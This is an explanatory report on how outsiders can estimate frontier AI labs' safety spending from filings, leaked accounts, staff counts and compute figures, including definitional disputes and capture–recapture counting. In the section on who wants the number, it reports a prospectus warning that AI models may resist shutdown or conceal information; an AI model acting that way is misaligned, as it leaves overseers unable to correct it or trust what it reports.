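# Estimating what frontier AI labs spend on safety when they do not publish a safety budget

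## What the labs disclose and what has to be inferred

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power (compute) that a lab uses to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. No frontier lab publishes an audited figure for it. Outsiders have to estimate it from staff counts, job advertisements, published papers, compute prices, executives' remarks and, since 2026, a few stock-market filings.

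Any estimate of a lab's safety spending depends heavily on what counts as safety, so a figure is nearly useless without its definition. A narrow definition includes only work whose main purpose is safety research, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A broad definition also includes misuse safeguards, content moderation, security, safety policy and a share of the work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

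### Where a lab's money goes

Most of a lab's costs are staff and compute. Some of the compute goes to inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, mostly for customers. The rest is R&D compute, which the lab uses for experiments, training and internal research.

Labs spend much more on R&D compute than on the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which roughly a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The paper found final-run shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Most safety experiments fall outside the final runs, so an estimator who starts from the published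 training cost of a well-known model is using a base several times too small.

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The research group Epoch AI used those accounts, along with press reports about Anthropic, to split all three companies' costs by type.

| Millions of dollars | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
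| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 (42%) | 2,700 (28%) | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | in staff | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 (45%) | 38 (12%) | 48 (15%) | 86 (27%) | 314 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 (59%) | 9 (3%) | 72 (23%) | 48 (15%) | 312 |

The Anthropic row uses the company's own projections from December 2025, as reported by journalists, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. But its revenue assumption of $4.5 billion was within 2% of the figure Anthropic later filed. Z.ai's R&D compute figure is probably too low because it covers only fees to outside suppliers and leaves out hardware the company owns. Even so, R&D compute is the largest item in all three rows. Multiplying the number of safety researchers by a salary therefore leaves out a lab's largest type of cost.

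### Why the accounts have no safety line

Companies usually group their costs by function, such as serving customers, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not to split it by purpose, so an experiment on stopping a model from deceiving its users and an experiment on making it write better code end up in the same total. A newer US rule, which applies to financial years starting after 15 December 2026, will require listed companies to break such totals into employee pay, depreciation and a few other kinds of cost. That should make staff costs easier to estimate, but the rule will not require companies to disclose what the staff worked on.

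Under the broad definition, safety costs also fall under several lines of the accounts, so no single line gives the total. A safety researcher's salary belongs to research and development. The compute for a safeguard classifier (a model that screens requests or answers for misuse while the main model serves customers) probably falls under cost of revenue, and a policy team's pay probably falls under administration.

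A lab could still choose to publish what it spends on safety. Accountants use a test called materiality to decide what should be disclosed, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a July 2026 analysis by Cape Fear Advisors, describes it as the company's own judgment about what a reasonable investor would find important. At a company with yearly costs of $34 billion, a safety budget of a few hundred million dollars is about 1% of the total, and a finance department could defend not reporting it separately.

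### The state of disclosure, lab by lab

Anthropic has filed the most. On 26 October 2026 it made public its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A first amendment on 2 November extended the accounts to the end of September. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. Anthropic reports its costs in the usual broad categories. In the first half of 2026, these included $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.74 billion for research and development, according to R&D World. These amounts must overlap, because their sum exceeds Anthropic's total operating costs for those six months.

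Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that covers the amendment, gives an amount for safety, though both could have missed a number in a footnote or in the running text of the filing. Sacra also notes that the compute line includes spending beyond serving customers, so the line alone is not enough to work out R&D compute. Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, but converting that share into dollars requires knowing the total spent on research compute.

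*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post based on a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company was downplaying to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the missing safety budget line is not evidence of a small budget, because a company selling shares may prefer not to advertise a large one.

OpenAI's accounts are public only through the press. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, June 2026) gives figures from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. It lists 2025 spending of $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. TechSpot attributes the rise in cost of revenue to inference, which is likely, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. None of the published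 lines is for safety, but Zitron describes the documents as detailed and has published only part of them.

OpenAI's audited accounts show that $10.59 billion of its research and development spending went to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. If so, R&D compute came to about $10.6 billion, or more if OpenAI also rented research capacity elsewhere. The remaining $8.59 billion is then a loose upper limit on what OpenAI spent on its entire research staff, including safety researchers.

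How far to trust leaked figures is a judgement call. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement on the numbers because she had not seen the documents and expected final versions to come with a share sale. Fortune's *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then announced a confidential S-1 filing, which the public cannot read. Until the leaked totals can be checked against a public version, they are good enough for estimating safety spending, because most of the other inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

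xAI no longer has accounts of its own that outsiders can see, because it merged into SpaceX. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026, and its AI unit contains both xAI and the social network X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That unit lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, and had $7.72 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Neither amount measures xAI's research spending. The loss includes X's advertising business, and capital spending on data centres is expensed gradually, as depreciation, whereas a lab that rents its chips records the full cost at once. Some of the data-centre capacity is also used by another lab. Cape Fear Advisors found an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for space in two of the company's clusters. SpaceX's company-wide research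 total is also a poor basis for an estimate, because about $3 billion of it went on the Starship rocket, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). None of the figures in these reports on the prospectus is for safety, and an estimator has to guess xAI's total costs before guessing the share spent on safety.

Google DeepMind's spending is the hardest to see. Its parent, Alphabet, reports research and development spending for the whole group, from search to self-driving cars, and its accounts have no separate segment for DeepMind and no line for AI safety. Alphabet puts the cost of developing Google's general AI models in a category called Alphabet-level activities, together with philanthropy and shared corporate functions. DeepMind's British subsidiary files yearly accounts, but these cover only part of the organisation, which since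 2023 has also included Google's former Brain team in the United States.

Other companies' filings fill some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, all made by other parties (compute suppliers, investors and funds). These filings can show what a lab pays for computing capacity but not what it runs on it, because the supplier sells chip-hours and has no reason to report whether a given hour went to an alignment experiment or a coding model.

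The labs' total costs also cover different things. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from those sales and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If the two labs had the same safety budget and the same sales, safety would therefore look like a smaller share of Anthropic's total cost. Research and development spending is a safer basis for comparison because it excludes the compute costs of these sales.

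### Who wants the number

A philanthropic funder deciding whether to pay for safety research at a university needs to know how many dollars the labs spend on safety, and the share of their spending that goes to safety is of little use. If the labs already spend a billion dollars a year on similar work, a ten-million-dollar grant should go to whatever they neglect. If they spend fifty million, the same grant equals a fifth of their annual spending and might go almost anywhere in the field.

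A legislator considering a minimum safety effort for all labs needs to know the share of spending that goes to safety, because a fixed sum would be trivial for one company and ruinous for another. Investors care how much a lab spends on safety, both because it is a cost and because they want to know whether it is enough to protect the company. Sacra reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of models resisting shutdown or concealing information, and of liabilities that could exceed its insurance. Someone weighing a job on a safety team probably cares most about how much compute is available per safety researcher and whether that amount is rising.

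The amount a lab spends on safety can rise while safety's share of its spending falls, and at a fast-growing company this will often happen. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent $200 million on safety in 2024 and $400 million in 2025. Its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion over the same period, so the safety share of that total would have fallen from 2.6% to 2.1%. The same $400 million would be 1.2% of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, so a safety share should always be given with the total it is measured against.

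### The spending identity

All the methods for estimating safety spending supply one or more terms of a single sum:

safety spending = (safety FTE × loaded cost) + (R&D compute spending × safety share of that compute) + payments to outsiders

FTE stands for full-time equivalent, one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. Loaded cost is what one employee costs the company in a year, including salary, stock, benefits and overhead but excluding research compute, which the second bracket covers. Payments to outsiders include grants, contracts with testing firms and similar payments. If a lab gives an outside group free use of its chips, that belongs either there or under compute, but it is easy to count it in both by mistake.

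The sum as written fits the narrow definition. The broad definition needs at least one more term for the inference cost of running safeguard classifiers on customer traffic, which grows with sales rather than with research.

Outsiders cannot fully observe any of the five quantities. Loaded cost is the easiest to estimate, since a company's average can be calculated if it publishes staff expenses and a headcount, though safety researchers may earn well above or below that average. Safety FTE can be partly counted from author lists and professional profiles, which tend to miss people who publish nothing. R&D compute is in the Hong Kong filings and can be roughly estimated for OpenAI, but Anthropic's compute line mixes it with other spending. Payments to outsiders are partly visible because some recipients announce their grants. The safety share of compute is the hardest to estimate because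 only the lab can measure it. For most labs, an estimator has to use an observable proxy, such as the fraction of the lab's published papers that are about safety.

Uncertainty about safety's share of compute matters because that share is multiplied by a very large figure. With OpenAI's R&D compute at $10.59 billion, each percentage point is worth about $106 million. That would pay for 106 full-time researchers at a loaded cost of $1 million each, a round number assumed for illustration. Miscounting the safety staff by fifty people would therefore distort the total less than guessing a compute share of 2% when the true share was 3%.

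## Decide what counts as safety spending

An estimator should write down a definition of safety spending before counting anyone. Labs draw their team boundaries differently, and the same team name can cover different work. An "alignment" team at one lab may study whether models deceive their users, while at another it may mostly tune the commercial product. An estimator who decides such cases while going through a staff list will be tempted to let the running total influence the decisions.

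The same definition has to apply to every cost in the estimate. If the people who train models on human ratings count as safety staff, the compute they use counts as safety spending too, and it may well cost more than employing them.

The narrow definition covers alignment research, interpretability research and dangerous-capability evaluation. The broad one adds everything from safeguard classifiers to policy staff, plus a share of mixed-purpose work, which makes a model safer but also more capable or easier to sell. Reasonable people disagree about whether to count nearly all of these items.

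### The contested categories

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and interpretability research aims to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand. Most people would call both safety work, but critics object to what "alignment" means in practice. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments on each side. Defenders say that alignment concerns only how readily people can direct a system, which they distinguish from what the system can do. Critics reply that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy preferences also makes it cleverer, and that these preferences are mostly about business tasks such as code completion and summarising. The criticism applies much more to tuning a chatbot on user preferences than to interpretability or research on deception. An estimator using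 the narrow definition should therefore classify a team by what it works on rather than by its name.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts them as safety research because the results inform decisions about safeguards and about whether to release a model. However, an evaluation makes nothing safer until somebody acts on the results. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates "safety progress", the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how risky that development is. It lists both among the things that safe development depends on, so evaluations should be counted but reported separately. Labs also test their models'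 coding and science skills for commercial reasons, and those tests should not be counted.

Training on human feedback is the hardest case and probably the one with the most money at stake. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also makes a model more helpful to paying users, and it reduces offensive answers, which protects both the public and the company's reputation.

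Some research on human feedback has a clearer safety purpose. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise models when people do not understand the answers well enough to judge them reliably. In one approach, called debate, two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help the systems then on sale, so a lab had little commercial reason to fund it. An estimator who can tell the two kinds of work apart should count the oversight research in full and treat routine RLHF as mixed-purpose.

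Safeguard classifiers block misuse, which is a simple reason to count them as safety spending. But a lab that doubles its customer traffic roughly doubles its classifier bill without learning anything new about safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, with classifiers on a separate line. In their illustrative disclosure, classifiers take 4% of all compute and research with minimal effects on capabilities takes another 4%, so counting classifiers doubles the safety share. Larsen and Dean's 2026 blog edition of the proposal also shows the split after the company has moved compute from capabilities research to other uses. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51% of compute and classifiers rise from 4% to 11%, almost in proportion. Building a better classifier is closer to research, so the staff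 who do it belong on a different line from the compute used to run it.

Content moderation prevents real harm, such as fraud and sexual images of children, but any large consumer website needs moderators, partly to comply with the law. Most of what they handle is very different from the large-scale accidents and misuse that worry safety researchers. Including moderation can also make comparisons between labs misleading. xAI shares a unit with the social network X, so a broad estimate of that unit's safety spending could mostly measure the cost of moderating social media posts.

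There is a stronger case for counting cybersecurity than moderation, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the lab's safeguards. But a company whose main asset is a file worth billions of dollars would guard that file even if it were harmless, and much of a security team's time goes to customer data and office laptops. Delaney and colleagues exclude protection against model theft from their definition, although they call it potentially valuable for reducing risk. An estimator could in principle count only the security spending beyond what the lab would spend for commercial reasons, but nobody outside the lab can tell how much that is.

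Safety policy staff write the rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, and without them a lab might not act on an evaluation result. But the same department often deals with governments too, and a lobbyist arguing against a safety law may have a similar job title to a colleague drafting the lab's safety rules. These teams are small, so misclassifying them will rarely change the total much.

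### Two published rules and why they disagree

Delaney and colleagues define safe AI development as developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. This covers more than alignment, since a model can do exactly what its developer intended and still help a criminal. It is narrower than the broad definition because it leaves out model theft, fixes to systems already in use, and "systemic" safety, such as using AI to strengthen society's defences against cyberattacks. They sort research papers into 11 categories, including interpretability, safety evaluations and enhancing human feedback, and put a paper that fits several categories into the one it fits best. They acknowledge in a footnote that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

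Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work rather than safety work. They want a law or a voluntary commitment to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, which requires a definition of that use. They set three criteria for the definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress. It must still work when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape it. Reasonable experts must also largely agree on how it classifies a given activity.

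Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that calling everything a company does "capabilities" would meet all three requirements. They accept a more complicated definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and preserves outside access to models, which spreads power and information. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total, but would give up either exclusion if it proved too hard to adjudicate.

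In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities than too little, because they have regulation in mind. A company loses some freedom in how it uses its compute if a regulator wrongly classifies a harmless experiment as capabilities research, but wrongly classifying capabilities research as safety gives the company a way around the limit that every competitor will copy. Dean and Larsen likewise count compute as capabilities if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Anthropic also counts mixed-purpose compute as capabilities in its own disclosure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

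Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. For a funder, excluding useful work because it also sells products is the costlier mistake, since the funder might then pay for the same work again. The two approaches conflict most over human feedback, which has more papers than any other category in the 2024 study, while Dean and Larsen's test excludes routine RLHF from safety work.

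An estimator can use Westover and Sheffield's rule to get a cautious minimum for safety compute, with two adjustments. First, subtracting their capabilities total from the overall total leaves narrow product development as well as safety. Larsen and Dean's blog edition calls research outside capabilities "safety research", which is right only if none of it is product work. Second, Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but an estimate in dollars has to include the salary of a policy analyst who never runs an experiment.

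### Three ways to count mixed-purpose work

An estimator can count mixed-purpose work in full, leave it out, or count a fraction of it.

Some work serves both safety and other purposes. Counting all of it is easy and gives an upper limit, but a lab can then raise its apparent safety spending by finding some safety benefit in work it was going to do anyway. Leaving it out gives a lower limit and is harder to exploit. Counting a fraction comes closest to what most readers want to know, but somebody has to choose the fraction, and the estimate can then be too high or too low.

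One defensible fraction is the share of the work that the lab would not have paid for on commercial grounds alone. If a lab has 160 people training models on human feedback and would have employed 120 of them just to make a better product, the safety fraction is 40 out of 160, or a quarter. The lab's managers could roughly guess the 120. An outsider has little to go on and should try a range, perhaps from a tenth to a half, before settling on a central figure.

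Ren and colleagues provided the best-known evidence against counting mixed-purpose work in full. They asked whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety measure something separate from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They then calculated each model's capabilities score, using the single weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their capabilities ranking.

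On two common benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, models' rankings closely followed their capabilities. The correlation with capabilities was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two benchmarks behaved much like additional capabilities tests. Their correlations with training compute were 79.8% and 61.5%. Many of the study's other safety benchmarks also correlated highly with capabilities. A lab could therefore train a larger model, get higher "safety" scores and announce progress on safety, a practice the study calls safetywashing.

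The models in that study are now several generations old, and its correlations may not hold for current ones, but its conclusion about definitions is less dated. Ren and colleagues want "AI safety" to mean research goals that are measurably separate from general improvements in capability. Under that standard, routine preference training would count as safety work only if it had a measurable safety benefit beyond what comes from making the model larger.

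But safety work can also be commercially useful. A bank will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably, and the same reliability may prevent an accident. If only unprofitable work counted, a safety method would drop out of the total as soon as it became good enough to sell, which is roughly what would have happened to RLHF. The correlations also describe benchmarks across many models, and cannot show why a lab started a given project or whether that project made its model safer. They are a good reason not to count all preference training as safety spending, but they do not establish that none of it should count.

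How mixed-purpose work is counted can also affect policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing a constant share to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. A legislator who wants to require a minimum safety share would therefore need to know how much of the qualifying work also advances capabilities.

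### One lab, several safety shares

Suppose a lab has 1,000 full-time research staff. Another 100 people, outside research, work on security, content moderation and safety policy. All the numbers are invented, and the table leaves out sales and other departments.

| Group | Staff | Narrow | Broad | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
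| Building safeguard classifiers | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Training on human feedback | 160 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Other model research | 740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 60 | outside total | 60 | 15 |
| Content moderation | 30 | outside total | 30 | 15 |
| Safety policy | 10 | outside total | 10 | 5 |
| Safety staff | | 60 | 240 | 155 |
| Total staff used for the share | | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Safety share | | 6.0% | 21.8% | 14.1% |

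The broad column counts a quarter of the human-feedback staff and everyone in the safeguards, security, moderation and policy groups. The fractional column also discounts the latter four groups, on the argument that a purely commercial lab would still employ many of the same people. It counts half of the classifier, moderation and policy staff and a quarter of the security staff.

The safety share more than triples from the narrow column to the broad one, although both describe the same lab and employees. More extreme definitions widen the gap. If 15 of the 45 alignment and interpretability researchers work on methods that also make models more capable, excluding them lowers the narrow share to 4.5%. Including all 160 human-feedback staff raises the broad share to 32.7%, about seven times that figure.

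Errors in counting people matter much less than the choice of what counts as safety. Missing five alignment researchers would lower the narrow share by half a percentage point, while raising the human-feedback fraction from a quarter to a half would raise the broad share by 3.6 points. An outsider could defend either fraction.

The lab could also move its human-feedback team into a department called "Alignment". An estimator who relied on department names would then count 220 safety staff instead of 60 and report that the safety share had risen from 6% to 22%, even though nobody's work had changed.

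It is also easy to divide by the wrong total. The broad count of 240 includes 100 people who are not research staff, so dividing it by the 1,000 researchers gives 24%, which is too high. The lab's safety share of R&D compute could be quite different from its safety share of staff, even under the same definition, because moderators need far less of that compute than people who train models.

### What every estimate should state

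- The lab, the legal entity and the period.
- Whether the definition is narrow or broad, and which groups of staff it includes.
- Whether mixed-purpose work counts in full, in part or not at all. If in part, the fraction, the reason for it and the result with a higher and a lower one.
- Where evaluations and safeguard classifiers go, with the cost of running the classifiers separate from the cost of building them.
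- Whether the figure is in people, compute or dollars, and the total behind any percentage. That total has to contain everyone and everything in the safety count.
- Whether contractors and grants to outside groups are in the figure.
- Any change of definition since the last estimate, with the old figures recalculated under the new one.

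## Count the safety staff and price their time

Once the definition is fixed, the estimator can calculate the staff term of the spending identity by multiplying safety FTE by loaded cost. The FTE number has to come from public information about individual employees. Anthropic's amended S-1 now provides a benchmark for loaded cost because it contains both the company's staff costs and its headcount.

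A count of safety staff needs a date as well as a definition. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 (Olson, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*) and about 5,300 on 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Dividing February's safety staff by September's total would understate February's safety share by about 60%.

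### Building the list

Listing teams before people works best, because the definition sorts work mostly by team. A lab's research pages, blog posts and the reports it publishes with new models usually name the groups that do alignment, interpretability, evaluations and safeguards. These sources leave out teams the lab has no reason to advertise, and a team can stay on a website long after a reorganisation has dissolved it. Small non-profits often list every employee, but labs with thousands of staff usually name only teams and a few leaders on their own pages.

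Most of the names come from papers. Author lists omit engineers who maintain internal tools, evaluators whose results go only to managers, and anyone whose work the lab keeps secret. They also include people who should not count, such as university collaborators, former interns, and capabilities researchers who helped with a single experiment. Papers often appear months after the work, and by then some authors have changed teams or employers.

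LinkedIn is better for checking who still works at the lab, though some people have no profile. It is worse for finding out what they do, because OpenAI and Anthropic both give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff". Wayt's *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* used LinkedIn and X to count the former Google employees xAI had hired, and reported "at least 40". A minimum is the right way to report such a count, because profiles can show that someone works at a company but not that nobody else does.

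Insiders know things that outsiders cannot find by searching. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) had left. An outsider with a list of departures could not have calculated that fraction without knowing how many people had been there originally. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date after they leave, and someone who left in protest may define safety work more strictly than the colleagues who stayed.

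It helps to ask an insider how many people were on one named team on one date, and which of them spent part of the week on other work. The answer to "How many people work on safety?" depends mostly on how the insider defines safety work. If two insiders have both looked at the same staff directory, their answers count as one piece of evidence.

### From names to full-time equivalents

Suppose an estimator finds 80 people through papers and 60 through LinkedIn, all of whom still work at the lab and fit the definition. If 40 people are on both lists, the estimator has found 100 people, not 140. Matching the names is easy to get wrong because a paper may have "J. Chen" where LinkedIn has a full name, and people change their surnames. Personal websites and employment histories settle most of the doubtful cases.

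The next step is to estimate the fraction of each person's time that goes to safety. If 70 of the 100 work on safety full time, 20 spend half their time on it and 10 spend a fifth, the total is 70 + 10 + 2 = 82 FTE. An outsider has to guess these fractions from job descriptions and the mix of each person's recent papers, so it helps to test other values. If the 20 people counted at half their time actually spend a quarter of it on safety, the total falls to 77 FTE. If they spend three-quarters, it rises to 87.

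People who do a little safety work are the easiest to overlook. If 200 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they add up to 20 full-time equivalents, though probably none of them would call themselves a safety researcher. Leaving them out makes the count 20 too low, while counting them all as full-time safety staff makes it 180 too high. The overcount can happen when an estimator takes literally an executive's remark that everyone at the company works on safety.

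### McAleese's counts of the field

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the whole AI safety field, including universities, non-profits and government institutes as well as labs. In 2022 he put it at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents. His preferred source was a web page listing an organisation's researchers, followed by people who worked there, publications and, last, LinkedIn's staff totals. That order suits a ten-person non-profit, but for a lab with thousands of employees, a well-placed insider is probably more useful than the website.

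*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the estimate to 604 technical FTE, spread over 67 active organisations, and about 500 non-technical FTE. For each organisation, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its output, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information".

His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about 20% below the new count. This is a weak test of the counting, even though the forecast looks reasonably good, because the same person made both estimates and the second covers more organisations. The gap could look the same if those extra organisations had already existed in 2022 and he had missed them.

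The table behind the 604 figure lists 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together, those 85 FTE are 14% of the field. The table also lists 5 at Meta's new superintelligence group, but it does not include xAI.

One reader was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were and asked how McAleese had arrived at them. He replied that one of his approaches was to estimate staff from a lab's research agenda and output. He counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and to the best of his knowledge each of the two labs had only a few. He accepted that he could be underestimating them, given how fast they were growing. He also acknowledged that he could be leaving out many other employees who work on safety some of the time and add significantly to the real total.

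His answer suggests that the lab rows are the least reliable part of the table. Almost everyone at a small safety non-profit counts as safety staff and appears on its website, but at a lab the method mainly finds teams that publish. Those teams are not a fair sample of the work inside the lab, and this selection bias makes the count too low.

Readers' corrections to McAleese's counts have mostly been upwards. In 2022 he doubled his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind, from 5 to 10 each, after readers commented. In 2025 one reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, put its technical staff at about 18 FTE, compared with his 10. The clearest downward correction was for a broad, non-technical institute listed at 25 FTE, where a staff member thought that perhaps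 a quarter of that number belonged in the table. Similar counts are therefore likely to be too low for labs and too high for broad research institutes.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had also revised his figures for past years upwards. He estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016 in his 2022 post and more than 100 in the new one. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the current figure is probably also too low, and the true one could be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025.

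McAleese gave two other reasons for the revision: he had added organisations and switched to a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. The simpler model puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, which is clearly wrong, and makes the field's growth look slower than it was, but it doesn't affect the 2025 total. The added organisations support the reader's suspicion, since a list that needed so many additions after three years probably needs more.

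McAleese's figure of 604 has no range. An older estimate, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, used three methods and excluded work that bears on existential risk only indirectly. It put the number at about 300 people in 2022, with a 90% interval (a range the estimator expects to contain the true value nine times in ten) of 100 to 1,500. An interval that wide is not much use to a funder, but it probably reflects the uncertainty at the time better than a single figure would.

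### Olson's count of four labs

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted only lab employees. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's commentary on the column, she found about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson calls the result "a rough estimate".

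Individual labs differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. *22 March 2026* (Evans, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, which would make its safety share 4.4%. xAI's share would be close to zero. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, and if it did so with the same 200 safety staff, its share would fall to 2.5%.

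Mentat criticises the column for not defining "safety" or disclosing the counting method. Alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and it is unclear which of them the 373 includes. The figure of 200 for OpenAI suggests a fairly broad definition, because it is eight times the 25 FTE (15 technical and 10 governance) that McAleese gave for OpenAI half a year earlier. Hiring is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Some of it must come from the definition, and some from people McAleese missed.

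Olson's figure also can't be compared with older ones to find a trend. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted only alignment researchers, who were 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff at the time (1.8%). Olson's 200 probably include several other kinds of staff, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI has since more than doubled its safety share.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including sales and administration. If half of the 11,000 were research staff, the 373 people would equal 6.8% of them. The count covers only people who work on safety full time, so it leaves out the part-time effort that McAleese worried about. For now, the 373 is best treated as a broad count with unknown boundaries and not averaged with McAleese's 85.

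### Estimating how many people are missing

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they have failed to see. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch and check how many are marked. If nearly all of them are, the first batch must have contained most of the population. The method also works with lists of names.

In the example above, 40 of the 60 people on the LinkedIn list are also on the list from papers. That suggests that the papers reveal about two-thirds of the lab's safety staff. If 80 people are two-thirds of the total, the total is 120. The Chapman formula makes a small correction for short lists:

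N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (81 × 61) / 41 − 1 ≈ 120

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists together name 100 different people, so about 20 are on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 90% interval for N is roughly 107 to 132. If the missing people spend the same share of their time on safety as the others do, the estimate rises from 82 FTE to 98.

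The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This is almost certainly false for lab staff, because people who publish a lot appear on many author lists and are also more likely to keep an up-to-date profile that mentions the research.

| | True number | On list from papers | On LinkedIn list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 100 | 72 | 55 | 40 |
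| Rarely publish | 100 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| All safety staff | 200 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Within each of the first two rows, the lists are independent of each other. The first list includes 72% of the people who publish regularly, so it includes about 40 of the 55 regular publishers on the second list. The estimator uses only the totals of 80, 60 and 40, which are the same as before, so it again gives 120. The true number is 200, far outside the interval. The estimate is too low because it measures the first list's coverage using only the people on the second list, who are nearly all regular publishers. About two-thirds of them are on the first list, compared with 40% of all the staff.

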